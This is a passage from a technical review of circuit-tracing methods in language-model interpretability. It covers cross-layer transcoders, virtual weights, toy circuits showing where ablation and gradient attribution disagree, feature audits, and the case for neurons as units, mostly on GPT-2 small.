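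A broader check compared how the same disturbance changed the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The match got much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the changes, which is a problem because the method's main attraction is edges that span many layers.

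The checks also can't detect influence that works by redirecting attention, because both versions hold attention fixed. When a prompt repeats "Aunt" and the model predicts "Sally", the graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. The graph also leaves out features that something else has switched off. Ameisen and colleagues could find these only by guessing which ones mattered or by comparing prompts on which they were on and off.

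### The greater-than task again

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied the method to GPT-2 small. The team trained a CLT on 100 million tokens of web text, with 49,152 features per layer and 589,824 in total. Its encoder and decoder vectors contain about 3.4 billion weights, 27 times as many as GPT-2 small has. For simplicity, they used ReLU instead of JumpReLU. The CLT had about 79 active features per token and reached 59% token accuracy, apparently the share of cases in which the replacement model's top token matched GPT-2 small's. It isn't clear that this is better than Ameisen and colleagues' 50%, because they left the easy tokens out of their test.

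They chose the greater-than task because Hanna and colleagues had already explained it with neurons, and because it depends heavily on the MLPs. They built an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten likeliest next tokens. They then ran the same sentence with about 100 different start years. For each feature f and each possible end year, they computed

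attribution(f, year) = a_f · Σₗ (d_fₗ · u_year)

where u_year is the vector the model uses to compute that year's logit. The table describes some of the features they picked out as clear or interesting.

| Feature | Start years for which it acts | Effect on the end year |
|---|---|---|
| 425,104 | Nearly all, with little variation | Raises years above 12, most strongly those above 60 |
| 407,684 | Nearly all, with little variation | Raises years above about 15, lowers earlier ones |
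| 461,858 | 06 to 14 | Raises years from about 10 to 30, lowers later ones |
| 349,410 | 11 only | Raises years around 11 |
| 402,486 | Below 27 | Raises early years, lowers later ones |
| 399,423 | Odd years | Raises even years, lowers odd ones |
| 475,549 | Mostly years ending in 1 | Raises years ending in 2 |

Another feature raises multiples of 5 and lowers their neighbours. The parity feature, 399,423, was the sixth strongest of 146 features for the answer "20". In ordinary text, it fires just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons" or "right or wrong". Goodfire's team interpret it as an abstract feature for opposition, with odd and even as a special case. The same observations would also fit a feature that does two unrelated things.

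The neurons in the earlier account responded to the start year in a graded way, favouring later years and suppressing earlier ones. The CLT features follow this pattern less neatly. The strongest, feature 425,104, barely depends on the start year and would promote 62 even after 1790, so it can't be making the comparison. Others act for only a few start years and look like entries in a lookup table. Feature 402,486 pushes in the wrong direction, though it ranked 14th of 137.

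Choosing features from a single prompt probably explains some of this. The graph for 1711 will favour features that are useful when the start year is 11, and a graph for 1760 would presumably contain narrow features for the years around 60. Goodfire suggests that combining scores over many prompts might remove distractors and give a cleaner circuit. The features in the neuron account came from many prompts, so the two accounts differ in how features were selected as well as in their units.

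For some features, the example texts and the attributions also suggest different functions. In ordinary text, feature 425,104 fires before the largest year in a list, and one example has the year in Roman numerals. This suggests that the feature does depend on the earlier numbers. Goodfire's team can't explain the mismatch, but they point out that the attribution counts only what each feature writes directly to the output, not its effects through later features or attention heads.

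This replication shows that a CLT can find features relevant to a known task with little manual work. It doesn't test how one feature influences another, because the analysis covers only the final token and the edges from features to the output. Goodfire also reports no ablations, so although the parity feature contributes to "20" in the CLT, we don't know whether GPT-2 small would answer differently without it.

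### What CLT-Forge adds

Training a CLT takes a lot of compute, and Anthropic has not released its training code. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open-source library that trains CLTs, labels their features and computes the graphs. The paper reports that the CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain 70–80% of the variance, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95. Its example graph for GPT-2, on the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", has a replacement score of 0.77.

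The explained variance is about the same as Ge and colleagues found for single-layer transcoders in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 small, so the CLT's advantage is shorter graphs rather than a more accurate copy of the MLPs. The two graph scores differ because small errors compound along a path. If 95% of the input at each step comes from known sources, about 81% of the influence remains after four steps. Both scores are higher than in Ameisen and colleagues' example, but they depend on the prompts, so they don't establish that GPT-2 is easier to explain.

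The team also tried training directly for a high replacement score. The results were unstable and noisy, so they went back to minimising reconstruction error as a stand-in for that score.

### Weights that hold on every prompt

An attribution graph describes one prompt. For a description that covers all prompts, one can return to virtual weights, which for a CLT are

V(s→t) = (Σ dₛₗ) · eₜ

summed over the same layers as before. Multiplying V by the activation of s gives the part of the edge that stays at one token and passes through no attention head.

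V is almost never zero. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and Goodfire's CLT has 589,824 features, so their directions can't all be orthogonal. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value. Among 589,824 random directions, the one closest to a given direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.17 with it. A list of a feature's largest virtual weights can therefore include many meaningless ones.

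In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study such accidental weights, which they call interference weights. By one of their definitions, a weight is real if removing it makes the model's predictions worse, and interference if removing it does no harm. The two kinds differed enough in size to tell apart in a simple toy model, but their sizes overlapped in a more realistic one that squeezed 128 features into 16 dimensions, so no cut-off could separate them. Olah and colleagues think interference may be the main obstacle to explaining models across all inputs. They add that Anthropic designed attribution graphs largely to avoid it, since a graph includes only features active on the prompt.

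The 18-layer model seems to have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features, computed all their virtual weights, and checked on about 150 million tokens whether the connected features ever fired together. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share connected features that never fired together. For large negative weights, never firing together could instead mean that the connection matters, because one feature might be strongly suppressing the other.

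They reduced the interference by combining the weights with co-firing statistics. Their measure, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) · average(aₛ · aₜ) / average(aₜ)

The fraction is the average activation of s, weighted by how active t is. If V is 2.0 but the features never fire together, TWERA is zero. If V is 0.3 and s has an activation of 4 whenever t fires, TWERA is 1.2. When ranked by TWERA, the connections of a feature for naming games made much more sense.

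Like co-firing, TWERA misses suppression and compares features only at the same token. Some connections with tiny virtual weights also rank highly because the two features often occur together.

### Do downstream connections predict steering?

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) includes a small test of whether these rankings relate to model behaviour. Anthropic researchers had noticed that CLT features with similar descriptions could have very different effects. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, two active features both seemed to be about green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

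The TWERA rankings suggested why. The feature that had an effect was connected to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", while the other was connected mainly to features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers then asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. This is a good test because the connections predicted an effect that the feature's description hadn't suggested, and did so on a new prompt.

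To see whether this generalised, they collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
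| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, partly because the researchers had chosen groups in which the descriptions looked alike. The downstream features helped modestly, but ten groups are too few to say by how much. No condition listed features by co-firing alone, so the improvement can't confidently be credited to the virtual weights. Nobody has reported the same test on GPT-2 small.

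### How many weights does a model need?

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by Anthropic researchers in the Transformer Circuits Thread, measures interference in a real language model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The researchers replaced the MLP with a transcoder and rewrote the model as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

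For the token "IN", the largest direct weight to an output supports "utions" as the next token, which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, the prediction gets worse. Other features have large weights that are clearly useful, such as one for Chinese text whose strongest connections are to pieces of Chinese characters. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes, so a weight's size is weak evidence of whether the connection is useful.

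The researchers made more progress by estimating how much each weight changes the model's output on real text. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the prediction loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But the helpful virtual weights still outnumbered the model's original parameters. Interference may therefore be only part of the difficulty, since filtering out all of it would still leave very many real connections, at least with features of this kind.

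### Training for fewer connections

If ordinary training produces features with too many connections, one could train for few connections from the start. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik and colleagues (2025) did this for single MLP layers in three Pythia models. They trained one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output, with a loss of

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |∂fⱼ/∂fᵢ|

The last term adds up the slopes of every output feature j with respect to every input feature i. It pushes the SAEs toward features where each output feature depends on only a few input features. Because the residual stream bypasses the MLP, these slopes measure what the layer computes and leave out persistence.

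A full table of slopes for a batch of text would have around a trillion entries. Farnik and colleagues allowed only k = 32 active features on each side, so at most 1,024 slopes per token can differ from zero. They also derived a direct formula for the slopes, so training a pair of SAEs with the penalty took 72 minutes, about six minutes longer than training two ordinary SAEs at 33 minutes each.

With λ at about 0.5 for Pythia-410M, large slopes became much rarer and the reconstructions were only slightly worse. Higher values of λ damaged the reconstructions, mostly on the output side. The features' automatic interpretability scores stayed about the same. As a control, Farnik and colleagues repeated the training on models with random weights. The slopes were much less sparse in those models, so the sparsity seems to reflect something that real models learn.

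A pair of features with a small slope might still have a large effect, as with attribution patching. To check, they lowered input features by 1, when the typical activation was 2.5, and the slope predicted the size of the change almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. This suggests that gradients through a single MLP are reliable, but the result doesn't carry over to slopes through many layers, where both Nanda and Marks et al. found the estimates unreliable.

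The slopes become small under this method but not exactly zero, and an output feature can depend on different inputs at each token. So the method doesn't give a fixed list of connections. Olah and colleagues mention a stricter idea, which is to learn a mask that removes most virtual weights altogether. Sparsely connected CLTs apply it to a whole model. They combine a CLT with SAEs on the attention outputs and compute each feature from a fixed set of earlier ones:

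a_d = σ(Σᵤ M V aᵤ)

M is a table of zeros and ones learned during training along with the features, σ is the dictionary's activation function, and V includes the attention weights when an attention head is involved. Two features are connected on all inputs or on none. The method can keep negative weights, so unlike TWERA it can capture one feature suppressing another.

In a preliminary test on Pythia-70M, reconstruction improved as the number of connections per feature rose, but the error stayed well above that of ordinary dictionaries because each layer worked from the imperfect output of the previous ones. Many features never fired, but this was nearly as common in ordinary dictionaries from the same training setup, so the sparse connections were probably not the main cause. With around 100 connections per feature, many features and connections made sense, but a list of 100 causes is still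 hard to use as an explanation.

A limit on connections could also remove real causes just because the dictionary divides them into narrow features. If a later feature responds to animals in general and the dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats, the later feature needs a connection to each of them. The masks take a lot of memory as well, because each pair of dictionaries needs an entry for every pair of features.

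### Does the graph describe the original model?

All these methods explain a replacement trained to imitate the model. As with single-layer transcoders, matching the model's output doesn't show that the replacement uses the same steps. Olah (2025) discusses this concern as "mechanistic faithfulness" in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. Ameisen and colleagues hope that training on varied text and matching every layer's output, instead of just the final prediction, makes the replacement less likely to use different steps.

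*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the training objective encourages this unfaithfulness, and the sparsity penalty shows why. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. Concatenated, these vectors have length √4 = 2. If four separate features with the same activation each write to one layer instead, the lengths of their vectors add up to 4. While the penalty is roughly linear, the single feature therefore incurs half as much of it. This is desirable when the four layers repeat the same information, but the penalty is also smaller when a later layer does something new.

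In a two-layer model, the first layer might check whether exactly one of a and b is true and whether exactly one of c and d is true, and the second layer might check whether both conditions hold. Only 4 of the 16 possible inputs produce the answer "yes". A CLT could give each of those four inputs its own layer-0 feature, which writes the answer directly into the second layer's output. Its reconstruction would be perfect and very sparse, but its graph would show one step where the model takes two. The paper reports this kind of shortcut in a Boolean toy model with a known circuit.

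GPT-2 small shows signs of the same tendency. In a CLT with about 10,000 features per layer, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while single-layer transcoders trained under matching conditions had similar numbers of active features in every layer. We would expect this imbalance if the CLT were moving later computations into early features. But a CLT that correctly merged persistent features would also place them early, so the imbalance alone isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

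A case from Gemma 2 2B is harder to dismiss. When the model continues the text of a common software licence with "sell", single-layer transcoders reveal features that fire on lists of present-tense verbs, both in this licence and in other texts. Suppressing these features changed the verb form in both the real licence and an invented one, so the model seems to use them. The CLT's graph contained no equivalent features and ran almost directly from early features to the answer. Someone reading that graph would conclude that the model had memorised the licence. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the single-layer transcoders may still describe some other part of this computation wrongly.

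Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a milder version of the problem. In the graph from single-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph didn't show this. But when they perturbed features and compared the replacement model with the original, CLTs and single-layer transcoders had broadly similar scores, so if CLTs skip steps much more often, this test doesn't detect it.

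Part of the disagreement is over what "direct" means. An edge from layer 2 to layer 9 in a CLT graph is direct in the sense that it passes through no other CLT feature. In GPT-2 small, the same influence may pass through several MLPs that each transform it. The edge can therefore correctly predict the effect of changing the early feature and still misrepresent the steps in between.

One could test this on Goodfire's graph. Judging by their numbers, the features in the table read the residual stream in layers 7 to 9, while Hanna and colleagues traced the task to the MLPs of layers 8 to 11. The CLT may therefore be attributing the later MLPs' work to earlier features. The test would remove the layer-8 MLP's output from the layer-10 MLP's input and leave it in place everywhere else. If the layer-10 MLP still favoured the same years, it would probably be reading the same information as the layer-8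 MLP, and merging their work into one feature would be reasonable. If its contribution fell sharply, it would be building on the layer-8 MLP's result, and the graph would omit a step.

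## Where the measurements disagree, and what tests of 2024–2026 show

Nobody knows the true circuit behind most of what GPT-2 small does, so when two methods disagree about an edge, it is hard to tell which is right. Made-up circuits small enough to work out by hand avoid this problem. In each of the four below, we know how the downstream feature depends on the upstream ones, so we can compare this dependence with how often the features fire together, the effect of removing one feature, and the effect that activation times gradient predicts.

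### Four circuits with known answers

| Circuit | Do they fire together? | Change after removing one feature | Change predicted by activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause: a word sets A = 1 and D = 1, and D does not read A | A and D: always | Without A, D changes by 0 | 0 |
| Redundancy: C = min(1, A + B), with A = B = 1 | A and C: yes | Without A, C changes by 0 | 0 |
| Cut-off: C = ReLU(A + B − 0.5), with A = 1 and B = 0.4 | A and C: yes | Without A, C changes by −0.9 | −1.0 |
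| Suppression: C = ReLU(A − I − 0.2), with A = I = 1 | I and C: no | Without I, C changes by +0.8 | 0 |

No column is right in all four rows. In the common-cause circuit, only co-firing is misleading, and more text won't correct it, because A and D fire together on all text. The "keys" feature that Moghadasi and Ghaderi zeroed is probably a real example. Mueller (2024) points out more generally, in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, that a theory equating causes with regular association produces false positives.

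Ablation can go wrong here too if the features come from residual-stream dictionaries. Suppose D reads the word's embedding, and A's direction happens to have a dot product of 0.3 with the direction D reads. Subtracting A then lowers D's input by 0.3 for each unit of A's activation. D does read part of A's direction, but the edge doesn't show that D uses anything an earlier layer computed about the word.

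### Redundant causes and backups

Removing either A or B from the redundancy circuit leaves C at 1, because the other is enough on its own. Removing both takes C to 0. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it.

A single ReLU feature has no upper limit, but the difference between two can have one, since min(1, s) = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) for any positive s. Attention also has an upper limit, because a head can't put more than 100% of its attention on one token.

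Mueller argues that methods that remove one component at a time systematically miss causes that can each produce the same effect alone, and may miss some kinds of feature more than others. But Mueller concedes that nobody had yet found this simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Several causes of one effect usually add up, so removing any of them makes some difference. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues reported in GPT-2 small a year later look like examples of the redundancy, though they connect attention heads and MLPs, not features. Searching for more examples takes a lot of computation, since 50 active features form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three to remove.

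The backup name movers in GPT-2 small's name-prediction circuit are a different case, because they act only when another head fails. Mueller classes them as preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would otherwise have broken. Suppose the main feature is A = 1, the backup is B = ReLU(0.8 − A), and C = A + B. Normally B is 0 and C is 1. Removing A activates B, so C falls by only 0.2, to 0.8. The gradient predicts a fall of 1.0, because a slight change in A isn't enough to activate B.

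In this example, the gradient describes the model's normal reliance on A better than ablation does. Removing A while holding B at 0 would also lower C by 1.0. Simple ablation finds A only if the backup is incomplete. If B made up the whole loss, removing A would leave C unchanged, so Mueller's statement that simple ablation would find the main cause and miss only the backup would not hold. One can find B by removing A first and then retesting the other features. Removing B as well takes C from 0.8 to 0.

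### Thresholds and suppression

In the cut-off circuit, C starts at 0.9 and can't fall below zero, so removing A can lower it by at most 0.9. The gradient doesn't account for this floor and predicts a drop of 1.0. The gap between the predicted and actual drops grows when C is closer to its threshold. If the formula subtracted 1.3 instead of 0.5, C would start at only 0.1. Removing either A or B would then lower C by 0.1, but the gradient would still predict drops of 1.0 for A and 0.4 for B. Transcoder edges overstate the drop in the same way, but they preserve the difference between A and B, which ablation doesn't show.

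Mueller points out that researchers usually turn continuous effects into a graph by keeping those above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the gradient graph for this last example would have an edge from A to C, but the ablation graph wouldn't.

Suppression is harder to detect with gradients. When I is 1, C is below its threshold, so a slight change in I doesn't affect C and the slope is zero. When I is 0, C is 0.8 and the slope is −1, but activation times gradient is still zero because I's activation is zero. This measure detects suppression only when it is partial, for example when I is 0.3 and C is 0.5. Co-firing also fails to detect complete suppression. Removing I reveals the edge if the researcher records features that were off in the normal run, as Udell did.

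Mueller recommends both removing features where they are active and injecting them where they are not. For example, injecting feature I on a text where feature C is 0.8 reduces C to zero. Injection also reveals redundant causes, as the restoration experiments for OR gates do.

Averaging the slope over several steps, as integrated gradients do, can also help, but the result depends on which features change together. In the suppression circuit, if only feature I goes from 1 to 0, the average slope gives the correct rise of 0.8. If A and I shrink together, A − I never changes and the estimate is zero. In the redundancy circuit, shrinking A alone gives zero, because B keeps C at its ceiling. Shrinking A and B together gives each 0.5, which adds up to the 1 that C loses when both are gone.

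### Two edges may not make a path

Mueller also warns that one event can cause a second, and the second a third, without the first causing the third. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive. But the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive, since without it there would have been no danger.

Feature A can influence B, and B can influence C, without A having any net effect on C. Suppose A raises both B and I by 1, and C = 1 + B − I. Removing A lowers B by 1, and removing B lowers C by 1, so both edges are real. But removing A lowers B and I together and leaves C at 1. Anyone who follows one of Udell's chains or an attribution graph from beginning to end could wrongly conclude that A affects C. Mueller advises treating each edge as a local claim and drawing no conclusion about A and C without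 testing that pair, unless all of A's influence has to pass through B. Such bottlenecks are unlikely among individual features, because so many parallel routes exist.

A feature can also affect a later feature while barely affecting the output, and a graph built around the output will leave it out. Marks and colleagues had found a layer-3 feature in Pythia-70M that helps continue lists of numbers, but it had no incoming edges in their graph. Mueller reran their method, targeting that feature's activation instead of the difference between two tokens' logits. The new graph led from layer-0 features for particular numbers, through layer-1 features for sequences of numbers, to layer-2 features for increasing sequences, and a parallel chain started from commas.

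The new graph also included features for citations in a particular format. These may reflect the texts in that dataset more than how the model continues a list. Mueller's remedy is to use more varied texts, so that features that matter in only a few texts fall below the cut-off.

### What to put in the feature's place

The ablations in the four circuits all set a feature to zero. Mueller notes that researchers generally consider setting other components to zero unprincipled, but that it makes sense for SAE features because zero is their default value. The main alternatives are to set the feature to its average activation or to its activation on another text.

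In the cut-off circuit, suppose A is 1 on 10% of ordinary tokens and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.1, and setting A to 0.1 takes C to 0, just as setting A to 0 does. Resampling A from ordinary text gives 0 nine times out of ten and otherwise leaves A unchanged, so C falls by 0.81 on average. The three methods give similar results because A is usually off.

Zeroing feature A and replacing it with its average give different results if the average comes from prompts that follow one template. If A averages 0.8 on those prompts, replacing it with 0.8 lowers C by only 0.2. This measures the effect of A's difference from its average, whereas zeroing measures the effect of A's whole activation. An open-bracket feature could therefore look unimportant when it is replaced with its average over a dataset where every prompt has an open bracket.

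An average activation can also be one that never occurs. Mueller borrows an example from Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre. Resampling only one neuron can move the point off the circle too. For example, changing (1, 0) to (1, 1) puts it 1.41 from the centre instead of 1. Resampling both neurons from the same token avoids this.

The choice of replacement values matters most when a researcher replaces every feature outside a proposed circuit, as in Udell's failed sufficiency test. *proof of concept debugger for a small llm* used cluster resampling, which takes replacement values from similar tokens, on the four-layer Shakespeare model with the GPT-2 design. This should keep the activity closer to what the model normally processes. But similar tokens may carry the information the researcher wants to remove, so a circuit could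 seem sufficient when it still depends on information from the replaced features.

Even zeroing may not remove the whole feature, because the sparsity penalty shrinks the activations in SAEs like Bloom's. In a toy model, Bal kept the same features active and refitted only their strengths, which rose by 22.5% on average. If GPT-2 small's SAEs needed the same correction, a feature with an activation of 4.0 would have a true strength of 4.9. Zeroing it would leave 0.9 in the SAE error, and the measured edge would be almost a fifth too small. The figure for GPT-2 small could be quite different, since the toy model represents 32 features in 8 dimensions.

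### Two audits from July 2026

Two papers from July 2026 checked whether features in GPT-2 small and other models have the effects that their directions suggest. Bal's audit of Bloom's layer-8 dictionary used 83 concepts, from geography to beekeeping, with eight prompts that contained each concept and eight that didn't. The difference in average activity between the two sets gave a direction for each concept, which could be compared with the features.

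One of the seven features (14%) that matched a concept with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 never fired on that concept's prompts, so ablating it there could not have any effect. With so few features, the 95% confidence interval for this share runs from 0.4% to 58%.

One feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal suggests that the dictionary may have too few distinct directions to separate unrelated concepts, but leaves the question open. The concept directions could also be inaccurate, since eight prompts on each side may not be enough to isolate a concept.

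In Bal's toy model, a feature matched a concept's direction almost perfectly but did nothing for that concept. Two concepts shared one direction with opposite signs, and the SAE gave them a single feature. Its direction matched both concepts with a cosine above 0.999, ignoring the sign, but it fired only for the positive one. Ablating it had no effect on the negative concept, but forcing it on with its sign reversed moved that concept 310 times as much as it moved the other concepts on average. A strong response to an injected feature is therefore not evidence that the model uses the feature on that text, which is a reason for caution with Mueller's advice to inject features.

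Bal's abstract is misleading when it says that, in a poor dictionary, up to 77% of the features that pass the usual cosine test have no effect. The 77% comes from all 22 closest matches, of which 17 had no effect, and only one of those 17 passed the test. In a rerun, 3 of the 18 features that passed had no effect.

Cho and colleagues tested features tied to single tokens in six models. They covered every layer in seven combinations of model and dictionary, 208 layers in all. In 178 of these layers, removing the features lowered their token's logit significantly more than removing comparison features did. The 208 layers include none from GPT-2 small, because they tested it at only one layer.

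Cho and colleagues also looked for redundancy. After removing a feature, they read the token's rank from the residual stream at the same layer and checked whether it stayed within about twice its original value. It did for 26.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, compared with 96–98% in the dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B and a related DeepSeek model. They conclude that other features compensate for the removed one in the Llama and DeepSeek models.

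Their logit measurements make this less certain. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median feature lowered its token's final logit by 0.37. In Gemma 2, where ranks were less stable, the medians were below 0.006. A token that is far ahead of its rivals can lose much of its logit and keep its rank, so a stable rank is weak evidence of redundancy.

The measured effect depends on the dictionary, even for the same model and token. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the token's logit by 0.38 with one dictionary and by 2.72 with another.

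Both audits test individual features rather than the edges between them. Bal measured the logits of words related to each concept, and Cho and colleagues measured the logit or rank of a token. A feature that never fires on its supposed concept can't support an edge about that concept. A feature that passes could still affect the output through any number of later features, which these tests don't identify.

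### Are features the right units?

Larger dictionaries tend to split one feature into several narrower ones. Cho and colleagues compared dictionaries for GPT-2 small that had 4 to 32 times as many features as the model has dimensions. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the share of single-token features rose from 0.8% to 1.48%, and their number rose from about 25 to 364.

Splitting a feature into narrower ones can make its edge disappear when effects are averaged. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for month names, and that feature adds 1.2 to a later feature about dates. A larger dictionary has twelve features, one for each month. On a prompt that mentions March, the edge from the March feature is still 1.2. Averaged over all mentions of months, though, each of the twelve edges is only about 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.5 would delete them all.

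Bal describes a related problem called feature absorption, in which a general feature stays off where a more specific one has taken over its role. If a dictionary has features for months and for "May", the month feature might not fire on "May". Ablating the month feature there would have no effect, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat May as a month.

The SAE error is a problem for any dictionary. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model predict as badly as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Nanda replied that the right scaling curve for converting worse predictions into lost compute is hard to find. Ablations that keep the SAE error in place avoid making the model's predictions worse in this way.

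Researchers accepted these problems because individual neurons seemed worse. Anthropic (2023), for example, described a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several groups re-examined this assumption in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and built a gradient-based method for tracing circuits through the neurons.

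*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one job. A companion paper from the same company, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presents neurons as sparse, predictable units that people can describe concisely.

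Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" on two very different prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though it could still add unrelated concepts on different texts. They also found that many neurons usually have to be changed before the model gets a fact wrong, so redundancy would be a problem for single ablations here too.

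The advantage of measuring connections between neurons is that they belong to the original model, so there is no reconstruction error and no replacement that might work differently. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, which form about 623 million pairs in different layers, compared with 40 billion for Bloom's features. But neurons cover only the MLPs. No neuron corresponds to the "inside square brackets" feature, because an attention layer writes it.

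The number of neurons that matter at once may be a bigger obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to prevent its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. The number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. The 14,000 were 37.9% of the smallest model's neurons, so that model has about 37,000 in total, roughly as many as GPT-2 small.

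Dictionaries use far fewer units per token, but most of Bloom's wouldn't meet this standard. For GPT-2 small, 2.9% of the loss is about 0.1. Of the five layers with losses in the table from Bloom's release, only layer 0 stays within that limit, even with only one dictionary inserted at a time.

The evidence for using neurons also comes mostly from newer models. Cammarata credits later changes in architecture with making the deep layers of image models much easier to interpret. GPT-2 small dates from 2019, so its neurons might be harder to interpret than Qwen3-32B's. On the greater-than task, Dunefsky and colleagues found that a handful of transcoder features did better than the same number of neurons. This result covers one task and one way of ranking the units, so it doesn't settle which are better for GPT-2 small in general.

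### When to call an edge a mechanism

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that interpretability has the same problem, and that even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. With billions of possible edges in GPT-2 small, some will pass any single test by chance. To call the edge from a feature A to a feature C a mechanism, one would want all of these results:

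1. A fires on the texts that the claim is about.
2. Removing A changes C on many prompts, and by more than removing other features that are equally active at the same tokens. Some of these prompts should differ in a controlled way from the ones that first suggested the edge.
3. Adding A where it is off changes C in the opposite direction. If C needs a second feature as well, the test has to use texts where that feature is on.
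4. The researcher has looked for duplicates and backups by removing A together with other likely causes of C.
5. Zero, average and resampled replacement values give similar effects, or differ for reasons the researcher can explain.
6. Blocking the proposed route, such as one attention head, removes most of the effect, and blocking other routes doesn't. If the proposed route runs through a layer's computation, the effect has to remain after subtracting what merely persists in the residual stream.
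7. A similar edge appears with a separately trained dictionary, but not in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights.

Without the test of the route, the other results could establish that A influences C, but not how.
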